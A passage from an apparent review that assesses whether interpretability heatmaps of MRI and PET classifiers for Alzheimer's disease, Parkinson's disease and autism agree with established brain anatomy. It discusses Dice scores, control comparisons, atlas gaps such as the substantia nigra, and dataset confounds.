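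The stage of disease also determines what a model can learn. Dementia causes widespread damage, so a model could use many different regions to distinguish patients from healthy people. Progressing and stable impairment differ much less in Ledig and colleagues' figures, and combining all the regional volumes distinguished them with a balanced accuracy of only 68%. A map of established dementia would be a poor reference for a model trained to tell them apart.

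Single studies of early disease also differ. *Early detection of Alzheimer's disease via multimodal MRI and machine learning* reports that people with mild cognitive impairment had lost volume in the left parahippocampal gyrus, the right thalamus and the right middle occipital gyrus. Of these, only the parahippocampal gyrus is usually listed for this stage. The early change in the hippocampus was mainly in the body of one subdivision, the right subiculum. An atlas that treats the hippocampus as a single region would dilute a change that small.

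### Patients who do not fit the map

Witherow, Evans and colleagues (2026) write in *Machine learning-enhanced non-amnestic Alzheimer's disease diagnosis from MRI and clinical features* that at least a quarter of people with Alzheimer's disease have no memory problems at first. These patients have the same amyloid and tau deposits, but the disease affects other abilities first and relatively spares the hippocampus.

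| Atypical form | Regions that shrink |
|---|---|
| Behavioural | Frontal and anterior temporal cortex |
| Language | Mainly the left side: temporoparietal junction, posterior cingulate and precuneus, later the temporal and frontal lobes and caudate |
| Visuospatial | Posterior parietal and occipital cortex |
| Motor | Temporoparietal cortex, posterior cingulate, basal ganglia, thalamus, insula and occipital lobe |

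Doctors often miss these forms. Witherow and colleagues compared doctors' first diagnoses in ADNI with later protein tests or autopsies. The first diagnosis was right for 93% of the patients with memory problems and 34% of those without. A model that used cognitive tests and MRI measurements from across the brain was right for 77% of the patients without memory problems. The atypical group included 87 of the 231 confirmed ADNI patients, but they were sorted by a single memory score, so some of the 87 may have had mild typical disease.

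If a classifier highlights the occipital cortex of a patient with the visuospatial form of Alzheimer's disease, it is correct, but a reference map of typical disease would count the region as unsupported. More worryingly, a strong highlight on a healthy hippocampus in such a patient would look like agreement with the map. Averaging over a whole group hides both cases because patients with memory problems outnumber the others.

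For this reason, Singh, Brima and colleagues (2025), in *An unsupervised XAI framework for dementia detection with context enrichment*, object to using one fixed map for every patient. They compare each person's heatmap with that person's own atrophy. For each region they calculate

W = (observed value − expected value) / standard deviation in healthy people,

where the expected value depends on the person's age, sex, brain size and scanner strength. They do this for the region's volume, its cortical thickness and its score in the heatmap. Their software then writes a short report that names a region only if all three measures are more than two standard deviations from normal. For a 68-year-old woman with mild cognitive impairment, it named parts of the left temporal lobe and the left temporal horn.

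This solves the problem of the single map, but it leaves out of the report any region that the model relies on and that has normal volume and thickness, so the reader sees only the agreements. When the report is used to check a model, the software should also list regions that scored high in the heatmap but show no visible atrophy.

### Measured agreement with 77 studies

Wang and colleagues scored heatmaps against a reference map that combined 773 locations from 77 structural MRI studies. They trained five types of three-dimensional convolutional network on scans from 502 ADNI participants, 250 with Alzheimer's disease and 252 healthy. The best network classified 87.25% of people correctly in cross-validation.

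They then drew heatmaps for this network with layer-wise relevance propagation, integrated gradients and guided Grad-CAM. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the scan, and guided Grad-CAM sharpens a coarse Grad-CAM map with a finer map of gradients. For comparison, they made a map from a linear support vector machine. They measured overlap with the Dice coefficient, which the last column of the table converts to the area both maps cover as a share of the area covered by at least one.

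| Source of the map | Dice | Area in both maps, as a share of the area in either |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.55 | 38% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.54 | 37% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.502 | 34% |
| Linear model | 0.363 | 22% |

All three heatmaps beat the linear model, and Wang and colleagues suggest that deep networks learn more meaningful representations. *Deep neural network heatmaps capture Alzheimer's disease patterns* (2022), a longer account of the work, weakens this claim. It gives the same scores for the heatmaps but 0.479 for the linear model, which reduces the deep network's lead from 0.14–0.19 to 0.02–0.07. The linear model's two scores probably differ because of different ways of turning its weights into a map. If so, the choice of mapping method affects the score more than the choice between a deep and a linear model.

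### What a Dice coefficient near 0.5 means

If the heatmap and the reference map are the same size, a Dice coefficient of 0.5 means that half of each lies inside the other. If the sizes differ, the same score can describe different results. A heatmap twice the size of the reference map scores 0.5 when it covers 75% of the reference map, with 62.5% of the heatmap falling outside it. A heatmap three times the size scores 0.5 even if it covers the reference map completely.

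The chance level also depends on the size of the maps. Two unrelated maps that each cover a fraction f of the brain have an average Dice coefficient of about f. A score of 0.5 is therefore strong if each map covers 10% of the brain and weak if each covers 40%.

Three details of the longer account help in reading the scores:

- The reported values are the best among 850 combinations of smoothing and threshold. A fairer test would choose the settings on one group of people and measure the overlap on another.
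- The researchers masked out the ventricles. The scores therefore describe agreement in the rest of the brain, and would be the same whether the network had relied on the ventricles heavily or not at all.
- In a separate test, they planted a signal in the hippocampus, so that they knew where the heatmap should point. The overlap was only 0.58 to 0.80.

Heatmaps scored 0.58 to 0.80 on the planted signal, where the answer was known and confined to one structure. This gives a rough idea of the best score to expect, so 0.50 to 0.55 on the real disease is a respectable result. However, some of the 77 studies probably analysed ADNI participants too, which may have raised those scores.

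### How much agreement comes for free

A high overlap is hard to judge without knowing what an irrelevant model would score. Leonardsen, Persson and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Constructing personalized characterizations of structural brain aberrations in patients with dementia*. They trained convolutional networks on 854 people with dementia and 854 healthy people matched by site, age and sex, and reached an AUC of 0.908. They made heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation and compared the average map with a meta-analysis of dementia studies.

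They then repeated the comparison with three controls: a network trained to recognise a person's sex, a network with randomised weights, and randomised images. They also masked the highest-scoring parts of each scan in 20 steps and recorded how quickly the dementia network's confidence fell. The middle column below shows similarity to the reference, with a maximum of 1. In the last column, larger numbers mean that confidence fell faster.

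| Source of the map | Similarity to the reference | Effect of masking |
|---|---|---|
| Dementia network | 0.64 | 0.231 |
| Sex network | 0.41 | 0.009 |
| Randomised weights | 0.40 | 0.002 |
| Randomised images | 0.12 | −0.001 |

A network trained only to recognise sex produced a map with a similarity of 0.41 to the pattern of dementia. Much of the dementia network's 0.64 therefore comes from features that any such map of a brain scan shares, such as the position of strong edges. The gap of 0.23 is better evidence than the 0.64 alone that the map reflects the disease. The masking test separates the maps more sharply, since only the dementia network's own map identified areas that its classifications depended on.

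This is the most convincing of the Alzheimer's comparisons because it tests plausibility and faithfulness on the same maps. An important limit is that the patients had several kinds of dementia, including vascular dementia, so the agreement applies to dementia in general. The nucleus accumbens (a small structure deep in the front of the brain), the amygdala and the parahippocampal gyrus had the highest scores in both the heatmap and the reference. The hippocampus was not in the top three of either map.

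Earlier work rarely had such controls. Munroe and colleagues describe three early studies of heatmaps for Alzheimer's disease that all identified the hippocampus and other temporal structures. Two studies in their table each used 344 ADNI participants, probably the same people, so their agreement is less independent than it looks. By 2021 researchers were building tools to inspect such maps. Dyrba, Hanzig and colleagues described one in *Improving 3D convolutional neural network comprehensibility via interactive visualization of relevance maps* (2021). They called hippocampal volume the best-established MRI marker of the disease, which explains why most teams looked there first.

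### Attention maps across two groups of patients

*Generalizable, Reproducible, and Neuroscientifically Interpretable Imaging Biomarkers for Alzheimer's Disease* (Jin, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) is an early attention-based study that remains useful because it tested its model on a second group of people. The model is a convolutional network with an added attention module, which assigns one weight to each location in the scan and multiplies the network's features at that location by it. These weights give a ranking without the column averages that a transformer's table of weights between regions requires.

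The study included 716 people from several hospitals and 1,116 from ADNI. A model trained on the hospital data classified 86.1% of the ADNI participants correctly, and one trained on ADNI classified 87.0% of the hospital participants correctly. The same network without the attention module reached 85.3% and 86.0% on the same two tests, so attention added about one percentage point.

Jin and colleagues averaged the attention weights within 273 atlas regions. The regional scores from two models trained on different people had a correlation of 0.59, which is evidence that the pattern repeats. Some of the agreement may come from the shared network design and atlas, and attention maps from untrained copies of the network would show how much.

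Agreement with the disease was much weaker. The correlation between a region's attention score and its loss of grey matter was 0.30 in the hospital data and 0.22 in ADNI. Squared, these correlations mean that atrophy accounted for only about 9% and 5% of the variation in attention. The weights of a linear model correlated even less with grey matter loss, at 0.09 and 0.11. Jin and colleagues conclude that their model captured the abnormal regions. It may have captured some of them, but most of the variation in attention came from something other than atrophy.

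The published list of regions looks more impressive than these correlations. It includes the hippocampus, parahippocampal gyrus, amygdala, precuneus and temporal lobe, along with the insula, thalamus and medial frontal cortex. However, the researchers displayed the top 30% of regions, or 82 of the 273. With a list that long, most of the expected structures would have a good chance of appearing.

In a further experiment, they divided the regions into groups by attention score and trained a separate model on each group. Groups with higher scores gave more accurate models, so attention favoured regions that contain information about the diagnosis. This supports their case, but it does not show that the original model depended on that information.

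The developers of a more recent vision transformer for PET scans used a simpler method. For each scan the model classified correctly, out of 580, they overlaid the attention map on an atlas and recorded the region containing the brightest point. In cognitively normal people, that region was most often the angular gyrus. Glucose use there falls in Alzheimer's disease, so normal uptake would be a sensible sign of health.

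The temporal pole had the highest count for Alzheimer's disease, which is also plausible, but the cerebellum ranked first for mild cognitive impairment, which is harder to accept. The developers cited recent work on cerebellar changes to support this result. However, researchers often use the cerebellum as a reference for PET brightness because the disease affects it relatively little, so a preprocessing effect is at least as likely an explanation. Counting one point per scan also ignores the rest of the map. The 580 scans included those used in training, so the counts do not show whether the same regions would rank first in new patients.

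### Two recent models with regional scores

The enrichment figures for *AdaptAD*, the model that reads each brain as 16 slices, cover 76 patients with Alzheimer's disease and 222 healthy people, all correctly classified. Enrichment here is a region's share of the heatmap relative to its size, with 1 as the expected value.

| Region | Patients | Healthy people | Patients divided by healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
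| Lateral ventricles | 2.82 | 2.50 | 1.13 |
| Hippocampus | 1.74 | 1.47 | 1.18 |
| Posterior cingulate | 1.59 | 1.22 | 1.30 |
| Thalamus | 1.50 | 1.27 | 1.18 |

In patients, the parahippocampal gyrus (2.06) and part of the fusiform gyrus (1.95) ranked between the ventricles and the hippocampus. The frontal pole (0.32) and lateral occipital cortex (0.28), which the disease spares early on, scored lowest. These low scores matter because a map that covered the whole brain evenly would also include every expected region.

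The regions ranked in nearly the same order in healthy people's maps. The model relies on the ventricles and hippocampus in every scan, which is reasonable because a healthy hippocampus is evidence of health. The last column shows what changes with the disease, and there the posterior cingulate ranks first of the four regions and the ventricles last. The patients' column alone would have suggested that the ventricles were the model's main sign of Alzheimer's disease.

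The amygdala's share of the AdaptAD heatmap was no larger than its size predicts, even though it had the largest effect size in Ledig and colleagues' data. It lies next to the hippocampus and shrinks along with it, so using both regions may not have improved the model's classifications.

In a study of 421 people, all seven image models put 2.2 to 4.0 times as much of their heatmaps on the ventricles as the ventricles' size would predict. They differed in the medial temporal lobe, where the ratio was 2.7 for MedicalNet, 1.6 for AdaptAD, and 0.9 to 1.2 for four of the others. Better agreement with anatomy did not go with better predictions. MedicalNet, which matched the anatomy best, was less accurate at staging than AdaptAD, and DAFT, which focused least on the medial temporal lobe, ranked in the middle for accuracy.

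Zhang and Tang (2026), in *RegionFM*, avoid heatmaps altogether. They split each brain into up to 15 anatomical groups and make a separate image for each one, with the rest of the brain filled in at that group's average brightness. A pretrained network turns each image into a list of numbers, and a linear formula turns each list into a contribution sᵢ. The model's output before conversion to a probability is

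output = b + s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₅,

where b is a constant. Because the contributions add up exactly to the output, the regional scores are faithful by design, though how the pretrained network produces its numbers remains unclear.

Zhang and Tang tested the model on two collections and ranked the groups by how much more they contributed in impaired than in healthy people.

| | OASIS-1 (226 people) | NACC (1,104 people) |
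|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.730 | 0.848 |
| AUC of a network trained on the whole scan | 0.760 | 0.938 |
| Five leading groups, in order | Parietal, lateral temporal, cerebellum, white matter abnormalities, frontal | Lateral temporal, ventricles and fluid, frontal, parietal, white matter |

Three groups appear on both lists. Two lists of five drawn at random from the 14 groups that both collections share would have at least three in common about one time in five, so the overlap is weak evidence. The medial temporal lobe, the best-established site of the disease, is on neither list.

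The design may explain part of the medial temporal lobe's absence. Zhang and Tang treat the left and right medial temporal lobes as separate groups but combine both sides of the other cortical areas, which splits the medial temporal contribution in two. An additive model can also spread credit among regions that shrink together, and filling most of a brain with one shade of grey gives the pretrained network an image unlike those it was trained on. The lateral temporal, parietal and frontal findings fit earlier MRI research, as Zhang and Tang report, but a reference map fixed in advance would have counted the medial temporal lobe as missing in both collections.

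### Why the ventricles so often outrank the hippocampus

The ventricles rank first in AdaptAD and in all six models its developers compared it with, although their standardised change in Ledig and colleagues' data is much smaller than that of the hippocampus. They rank first partly because their change covers about 16 times as much of the scan. On average, patients' ventricles were 17.8 cubic centimetres larger than expected, while the hippocampus was 1.1 cubic centimetres smaller. The hippocampus has the larger effect size because its volume varies much less from person to person. Software that outlines the hippocampus first can make use of this, but a network that starts from the raw image has to find the structure itself.

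The ventricles are also easier to see because they contain dark fluid against brighter tissue, and they remain easy to outline even in low-resolution scans (Chen, Doering and colleagues, 2025, *Lateral Ventricle Volumes Predict Hippocampal Volume and Cognition*). The AdaptAD paper similarly suggests that the model relies partly on the space left by lost tissue, a signal less sensitive to small errors in aligning the scans.

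The mapping methods probably add to the effect, since some highlight strong edges regardless of what the network learned. AdaptAD's maps also multiply the gradient at each point by that point's rescaled brightness. If the rescaling puts average tissue near zero, dark fluid gets a value far from zero and scores highly even where the gradient is ordinary.

The ventricles are large and easy to see, but their expansion is not specific to Alzheimer's disease. They also expand in healthy older people, by about 2.8% a year compared with 7.2% in patients. *The utility of explainable AI for MRI analysis* describes high relevance in shrinking grey matter around the ventricles for models that predict age from a scan. A dementia classifier that relies on the ventricles may therefore be measuring general ageing, and is likely to misclassify healthy people whose ventricles are large for their age.

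The label "ventricles" can also obscure the expected anatomy. The temporal horn, the part of the ventricles that borders the hippocampus, widens as the hippocampus shrinks. Its effect size of 1.27 is well above the 0.90 for the ventricles as a whole. When the AdaptAD researchers hid one slice at a time, the model's output changed most, by 0.047 to 0.064, for the three slices through the front of the hippocampus and the neighbouring temporal horns, compared with 0.005 to 0.010 for slices higher in the brain. Hiding a slice removes the hippocampus and the horn together, so the test cannot show which of them the model used.

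Whether highlighted ventricles count as agreement depends on the reference map. A meta-analysis limited to grey matter excludes the ventricles, so highlights there would be unsupported. Slimi and colleagues, however, listed the ventricles among the expected signs of the disease. One reasonable rule for structural MRI is to include the temporal horns in the map and score the rest of the ventricles separately, as a marker of ageing and general tissue loss.

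## Parkinson's disease: the key region is small and often outside the atlas

The hippocampus, the best-known site of Alzheimer's disease, is large enough to measure on an ordinary MRI scan and loses about a sixth of its volume. The corresponding site in Parkinson's disease is the substantia nigra, which is about the size of a kidney bean on each side of the midbrain, the top part of the brainstem. It hardly stands out from its surroundings on ordinary MRI, and many atlases have no label for it. A classifier's ranking of regions can therefore omit it regardless of what the model learned.

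### What the disease does, and which scans show it

Cells in the substantia nigra make dopamine and deliver it to the striatum (the putamen and caudate nucleus). These cells die in Parkinson's disease. Many of them sit in five dense clusters called nigrosomes, and the loss begins in the largest, nigrosome 1, and is most severe there (Brammerloh, Alkemade and colleagues, *A neuroimaging atlas of the nigrosomes in the substantia nigra*, 2026). By the time movement symptoms appear, an estimated 50–70% of the dopamine cells have degenerated (Datta, Debnath and colleagues, *A Sparse-Attention Deep Learning Model Integrating Heterogeneous Multimodal Features*, 2026).

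Each type of scan registers a different consequence of this loss.

| Scan | Usual finding in Parkinson's disease |
|---|---|
| Neuromelanin-sensitive MRI | Weaker signal in the substantia nigra, as cells containing the dark pigment neuromelanin disappear |
| Iron-sensitive MRI | More iron in the substantia nigra, and loss of a small bright area inside it |
| Dopamine transporter SPECT | Low signal in the putamen, usually worse at the back and on the side opposite the worse symptoms |
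| FDG-PET | Relatively high glucose use in the putamen, globus pallidus, thalamus, pons and cerebellum, and relatively low use in premotor and posterior parietal cortex |
| Resting-state functional MRI | Often weaker connectivity between the back of the putamen and the sensorimotor cortex, though results vary |
| Ordinary structural MRI | Very small differences early in the disease |

Dopamine transporter SPECT uses a radioactive tracer that attaches to a protein on dopamine nerve endings. In Parkinson's disease, the signal drops in the putamen because the nerve endings there belong to cells in the substantia nigra, which degenerate. The globus pallidus, next to the putamen, is another deep structure that helps control movement.

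### How little ordinary MRI shows

For *International Multicenter Analysis of Brain Structure Across Clinical Stages of Parkinson's Disease* (Laansma, Bright and colleagues, 2021), the ENIGMA consortium's Parkinson's group pooled structural scans from 2,357 patients and 1,182 healthy people. The patients' cortex was thinner in 38 of 68 regions, but the largest effect size was only 0.20. Their putamen was about 2% smaller on each side (effect size 0.14), their left amygdala was slightly smaller (0.13), and their left thalamus was slightly larger (0.13).

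A randomly chosen Parkinson's patient has a smaller putamen than a randomly chosen healthy person only about 54% of the time, by the same calculation that gave 86% for the hippocampus in Alzheimer's disease. A study would need about 800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the putamen difference at the usual significance threshold, compared with fewer than ten for the hippocampus. Laansma and colleagues note that their statistical method tends to give low effect sizes, but that is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference in effect size.

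They also compared patients at each stage of the Hoehn and Yahr scale with healthy people of similar age and sex. The scale runs from stage 1, when symptoms affect one side of the body, to stage 5, when the patient is confined to a bed or wheelchair. Where the table gives two figures, the first is for the left side. A dash means no statistically significant difference.

| Stage | Patients | Largest cortical thinning | Putamen | Amygdala | Hippocampus |
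|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 435 | −0.22 | – | – | – |
| 2 | 940 | −0.18 | −0.15, −0.15 | −0.16, −0.12 | – |
| 3 | 258 | −0.37 | −0.27, −0.24 | −0.44, −0.32 | −0.24, −0.28 |
| 4–5 | 83 | −0.58 | −0.42, −0.47 | −0.64, −0.55 | −0.55, −0.61 |

At stage 1, five cortical regions were thinner, all in the temporal and parietal lobes, and no deep structure was smaller. A reference map for early Parkinson's disease on structural MRI would therefore leave out the putamen. However, *A worldwide study of subcortical shape as a marker for clinical staging* used a finer measurement, local thickness at 27,120 points on the surfaces of deep structures, in 2,525 patients and found a thinner putamen from stage 1.

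The ENIGMA results have two weaknesses as a reference. The volume analysis covered eight deep structures on each side but not the substantia nigra, so it cannot support or contradict a model that highlights that region. Also, 347 of the patients came from PPMI, so the reference partly overlaps with the training data of many Parkinson's classifiers.

### Why the substantia nigra may be unable to appear

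Neither the original AAL atlas, the source of the usual 90 regions, nor its second version defines the substantia nigra. The third version, described in *Automated anatomical labelling atlas 3* (Rolls, Huang and colleagues, 2020), added it along with several other small midbrain and brainstem nuclei. That version was released in August 2019, according to CNRS, the French national research organisation. A study that uses the 90 regions today therefore relies on an old atlas, though often for a good reason, such as comparing its model's accuracy with that of earlier models.

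Switching to the new version of the atlas does not fully solve the problem. Rolls and colleagues warn that the usual way of aligning a scan to a template is not precise enough for the pars compacta, the thin part of the substantia nigra that contains the dopamine cells. They advise checking its exact position in each person, which few machine-learning studies with hundreds of scans are likely to do.

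The new version also affects other parts of a ranking because it divides each thalamus into 15 parts. The smallest is 8 cubic millimetres, or one voxel in a scan with 2-millimetre spacing. Researchers should merge these parts before counting matches, as with the three parts of the inferior frontal gyrus.

Researchers often smooth functional MRI scans to reduce noise, which makes the problem worse. The filter is typically bell-shaped and about 6 millimetres wide at half its height. In a flat sheet of tissue 3 millimetres thick, only about 44% of the smoothed signal at the centre would come from the sheet itself. For a sheet half a millimetre thick, about 8% would. The nigrosomes are close to that size, and Brammerloh and colleagues put the alignment error of the best atlases of deep structures at about half a millimetre too, so a label could miss its target entirely.

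An atlas published in August 2026 is the first to place the five nigrosomes in a standard MRI space. It is based on the brains of four donors, and the nigrosomes' positions overlapped only partly between donors. Researchers still disagree about whether the bright area on iron-sensitive scans is nigrosome 1.

### What models highlighted on ordinary and diffusion scans

Moroze, Zikopoulos and Yazdanbakhsh (2025), in *Explainable 3D CNNs link regional and network level disruption*, used an atlas of 414 areas that includes the substantia nigra, which avoids the missing-label problem. They trained a convolutional network on ordinary structural scans from PPMI, 100 from people with Parkinson's disease, mostly early-stage, and 100 from healthy people. Its accuracy was 84.5%. In the Grad-CAM maps of correctly classified patients, the left frontal lobe scored highest. The brain network that includes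 the substantia nigra and striatum scored lowest of those they examined.

Given the ENIGMA figures, low scores there are expected for early disease on this type of scan. The frontal result is harder to judge because the same highlight would match one reference but be mostly unsupported by another. Moroze and colleagues cite an earlier study that found left frontal thinning in the first ten years of symptoms, but Laansma and colleagues found that the frontal cortex kept its thickness until later stages. At stage 1, they found only a smaller surface area at the left frontal pole.

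Moroze and colleagues argue that the substantia nigra still mattered, because its scores rose with the severity of movement symptoms. Scores within its network were also correlated, with an average rank correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.32 between those areas and the whole brain. The link with symptoms is interesting, but the correlation within the network is weak evidence. Grad-CAM maps are coarse, so small areas close to each other receive similar values regardless of the disease. A comparison with equally close areas outside the network would show how much of the correlation is due to proximity.

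A much larger study added diffusion MRI, which measures how water moves through tissue and can reveal damage before a structure shrinks. *Exploiting macro- and micro-structural brain changes for improved Parkinson's disease classification* (Camacho, Wilms and colleagues, 2024) combined scans of 611 patients and 653 healthy people from eight studies. Its network reached an AUC of 0.89 and an accuracy of 80.8%, while networks given only the ordinary structural images reached AUCs of 0.83 and 0.85. SmoothGrad maps gave the most weight to fractional anisotropy, a measure of how strongly water movement favours one direction. The most heavily weighted regions included the brainstem, both thalami, the right amygdala, the right hippocampus and much of the temporal, parietal and occipital cortex.

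Camacho and colleagues describe this list as consistent with existing knowledge, but the atlas they used to name the regions has only one label for the entire brainstem, so a high score there could come from the substantia nigra or from somewhere several centimetres lower. They also cite Braak's staging model, in which abnormal protein spreads from the brainstem through deep structures to the cortex. By the final stage, the protein has spread through so much of the brain that almost any list of regions would agree with the model.

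A more serious doubt is that the network could have learned to recognise which study a scan came from. ADNI supplied 285 healthy people and no Parkinson's patients, UK Biobank supplied 192 healthy people and 42 patients, and most of the other studies supplied far more patients than healthy people. Guessing the more common group in each study, without looking at the brain, would be right for 1,046 of the 1,264 people (83%), slightly better than the network's accuracy. The researchers gave less weight in training to groups that came mainly from one study, and the network may well have learned real signs of disease. But they did not correct for differences between scanners, which a network could use to identify the study. Reporting accuracy separately for each study that included both groups would help to settle the question.

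The study mix also affects their finding that diffusion measures mattered more in early patients. They defined early patients as those from PPMI, so comparing early patients with the rest also meant comparing PPMI with the other studies.

Neither HOI-Brain nor ContrastPool reported the putamen among its leading regions on PPMI functional MRI data, and ContrastPool could not have done so because its atlas covers only the cortex.

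High accuracy doesn't help if it comes from something other than the scan. Datta and colleagues classified 703 PPMI participants with 98% accuracy using a model that weights different types of data by attention. About 60% of the weight went to clinical assessments, including the standard rating scale for movement symptoms. Doctors diagnose Parkinson's disease from those symptoms, so the inputs nearly contained the diagnosis. The imaging data consisted of cortical thickness and 13 volume measurements, and the attention weights compare types of data instead of brain regions.

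### What models highlighted on iron-sensitive scans

Quantitative susceptibility mapping is a form of MRI that estimates the iron content of tissue. *GateFuseNet* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combined it with ordinary structural images from 161 patients and 155 healthy people. The network reached 85.0% accuracy and an AUC of 0.92 on 64 people held back for testing. Its Grad-CAM maps were strongest in the globus pallidus and the substantia nigra, which the researchers say closely matches the known pathology.

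The substantia nigra is the expected region for this type of scan, but the design helped the network find it. Besides the two images, the network received masks marking the substantia nigra, putamen, caudate nucleus, globus pallidus and subthalamic nucleus on each side. Feeding information from the images into the branch that processed these masks gave 85.0% accuracy, compared with 77.1% and 78.4% when the information went into one or the other image branch instead. The masks are probably a sensible way to improve a diagnosis, but they weaken the anatomical check because the researchers had already supplied the locations of these structures. The contrast between the five structures is still informative, although the globus pallidus is rich in iron in healthy people too, and the map may partly reflect that.

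A stricter test would give the network the same images with masks of five unrelated structures, or with no masks. If the substantia nigra still ranked high, the result would be much stronger evidence.

Kristoffersen, Unsgård and colleagues (2026), in *7 Tesla Quantitative MRI and Machine Learning for Exploratory Motor Subtype Stratification*, used a scanner with more than twice the usual field strength, which shows small deep structures more clearly. They avoided functional MRI because its measurements depend heavily on whether patients have taken their dopamine medication. They measured nine structures, including the substantia nigra, in 24 patients and 21 healthy people. They described each structure by its volume and 24 statistics from three maps of tissue properties, which gave 225 numbers per person.

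They expected the substantia nigra to rank high, but it rarely did. They listed the top features for three tasks: separating patients from healthy people, separating two subtypes of the disease, and sorting people into all three groups. Only one of the 68 entries concerned the substantia nigra. If the entries had been spread evenly over the nine structures, it would have had seven or eight.

Their explanation is that averaging over the whole substantia nigra may have hidden the early damage, which is concentrated around nigrosome 1. For example, if a damaged part made up a tenth of the structure and its signal changed by 30%, the average would change by only 3%. This is plausible, and the nigrosome atlas now makes it testable. However, the statistics also included the minimum, maximum and fifth percentile, which could have shown a local change that the average missed.

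The rankings were also unstable, because with 45 people and 225 features, a different sample could easily have produced a different list. The best classifier that used all 225 features separated patients from healthy people with 69% accuracy, and one type of classifier did better with the volume of the putamen alone than with all 225. When the researchers searched every combination of 12 promising features, accuracy rose to 82% for this task and 100% for distinguishing the subtypes, but they concede that these figures may be artificially high.

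All three classifiers that ranked features for separating patients from healthy people put the red nucleus, a neighbour of the substantia nigra, first. The red nucleus may carry a real sign of the disease, but the patients were on average more than five years older than the healthy group, and the software that outlined both structures was trained mostly on scans of healthy young adults. Either could have affected the result.

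### Which scan makes the check informative

Agreement with known anatomy is most informative when the disease strongly changes a known region, the atlas includes that region, and the model could have relied on something else. A model trained on ordinary structural MRI could rely on other features, but these scans do not show a strong change in the substantia nigra, at least in early disease. If the model does not highlight the substantia nigra, we therefore learn little about the model. If it does, the researcher should ask how, because the region has so little contrast on these scans.

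Dopamine transporter scans, by contrast, show a strong effect of the disease, but the tracer collects mainly in the striatum, so a map has few other places to highlight. A harder test would be whether the model relies more on the back of the putamen than on the caudate nucleus, and more on the side of the brain opposite the patient's worse symptoms. PPMI required an abnormal transporter scan before enrolling its original group of patients, so a classifier trained on those scans partly learns the entry rule.

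Neuromelanin-sensitive and iron-sensitive MRI come closest to meeting all three conditions, provided the model's input covers the whole midbrain and includes no mask marking the expected region. Researchers could then compare the importance of the substantia nigra with that of the surrounding tissue. These scans also seem to contain enough information for accurate classification. *An Explainable Approach to Parkinson’s Diagnosis Using the Contrastive Explanation Method* summarises a 2024 study by Welton and colleagues in which a combined measure of iron and neuromelanin in the midbrain reached an AUC of 0.94, and two deep learning models reached 0.92 and 0.90. The 2024 study used no explanation method, so it has no ranking of regions to check.

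FDG-PET is also useful because the Parkinson's pattern includes regions of relatively high and relatively low glucose use across the whole brain, so a model's attention map could fail to match it in many places. Attention scores have no sign, so researchers would need to check separately whether glucose use is relatively high or low in each region.

### Separating Parkinson's disease from related disorders

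Doctors often have to decide which movement disorder a patient has, which requires a different reference map. Progressive supranuclear palsy (PSP) causes early falls and trouble moving the eyes, and multiple system atrophy (MSA) combines movement problems with failures of automatic functions such as blood pressure control. Both can look like Parkinson's disease at first, and both also destroy dopamine cells in the substantia nigra and lower the transporter signal in the striatum.

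A region that is similarly abnormal in both groups does little to distinguish them. Suppose the substantia nigra has an effect size of 1.5 in Parkinson's disease and 1.5 in PSP, each compared with healthy people. The difference between the two diseases is then about zero, so a good classifier should give the region little weight. As with prodromal and diagnosed Parkinson's disease, the reference studies must compare the same two groups as the model.

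| Comparison | Regions that should rank high |
|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease and healthy people | Substantia nigra and putamen, if the scan can show the change |
| Parkinson's disease and PSP | Midbrain as a whole, nearby nerve tracts to the cerebellum, and the third ventricle |
| Parkinson's disease and MSA | Putamen, pons and cerebellum |

*A Hybrid CNN and ML Framework for Multi-modal Classification of Movement Disorders* (Li, Kristjánsdóttir and colleagues, 2026) describes models that distinguish Parkinson's disease, progressive supranuclear palsy (PSP) and multiple system atrophy (MSA) by combining a convolutional network with the volumes of 12 deep brain structures. They were trained on structural scans of 285 people with Parkinson's disease, 192 with PSP and 77 with MSA. The AUC was 0.95 for PSP against Parkinson's disease, 0.86 for MSA against Parkinson's disease and 0.92 for PSP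 against MSA. Ordinary structural MRI works far better for these distinctions than for early Parkinson's disease because PSP and MSA visibly shrink parts of the brain.

For the classification of PSP against Parkinson's disease, the Grad-CAM maps were strongest in the back part of the midbrain, with further highlights in the ventricles and striatum. The midbrain result fits the known anatomy of PSP, in which shrinkage there gives the brainstem a shape in side view that radiologists call the hummingbird sign. The network had only three branches, for the brainstem, the ventricles and the striatum, so its maps could not highlight the rest of the brain. The absence of highlights elsewhere therefore does not support Li and colleagues' claim that the model ignores irrelevant background.

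The comparison of inputs is better evidence. A network that received only the outlines of the 12 structures reached an AUC of 0.94, and the volumes of the 12 structures alone gave 0.90. Size and shape therefore carry most of the useful information, as expected from the anatomy of PSP. Removing one branch at a time would show how much of that information comes from the midbrain, which these tests do not.

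The midbrain tissue that this model highlights lies behind the substantia nigra and points to PSP. A reader who checked the model against a map of Parkinson's disease might wrongly conclude that it had found the substantia nigra.

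## Autism: no settled anatomical map to compare with

Nobody has found a site in the brain that characterises autism, whereas neurologists know which cells Parkinson's disease destroys, even when a scan cannot show the damage. Clinicians diagnose autism from behaviour, using interviews and structured observation, typically when a child is about three and a half. Garcia and Kelly (2022) write in *Towards 3D Deep Learning for neuropsychiatry* that no compelling brain-based marker has emerged despite substantial research. This is partly because the diagnosis covers very different people, many of whom also have ADHD, anxiety, epilepsy or another condition.

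The studies that could supply a reference map for autism report small, scattered differences, and these often change from one sample to the next.

### Small differences in brain structure

The ENIGMA consortium, which pooled scans of Parkinson's patients, has done the same for autism. In *Cortical and Subcortical Brain Morphometry Differences Between Patients With Autism Spectrum Disorder*, van Rooij, Anagnostou and colleagues combined structural MRI scans of 1,571 autistic and 1,651 non-autistic people, aged 2 to 64, from 49 sites. They compared the thickness and surface area of 34 cortical regions and the volumes of the ventricles and seven deep structures, averaging each measurement across the two sides of the brain.

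The table gives a selection of their results. A negative effect size means that the region was thinner or smaller in autistic people.

| Region | Measure | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Entorhinal cortex | Thickness | −0.21 |
| Rostral middle frontal gyrus | Thickness | +0.20 |
| Fusiform gyrus | Thickness | −0.19 |
| Medial orbitofrontal cortex | Thickness | +0.15 |
| Nucleus accumbens | Volume | −0.13 |
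| Heschl's gyrus | Thickness | −0.12 |
| Amygdala | Volume | −0.08 |
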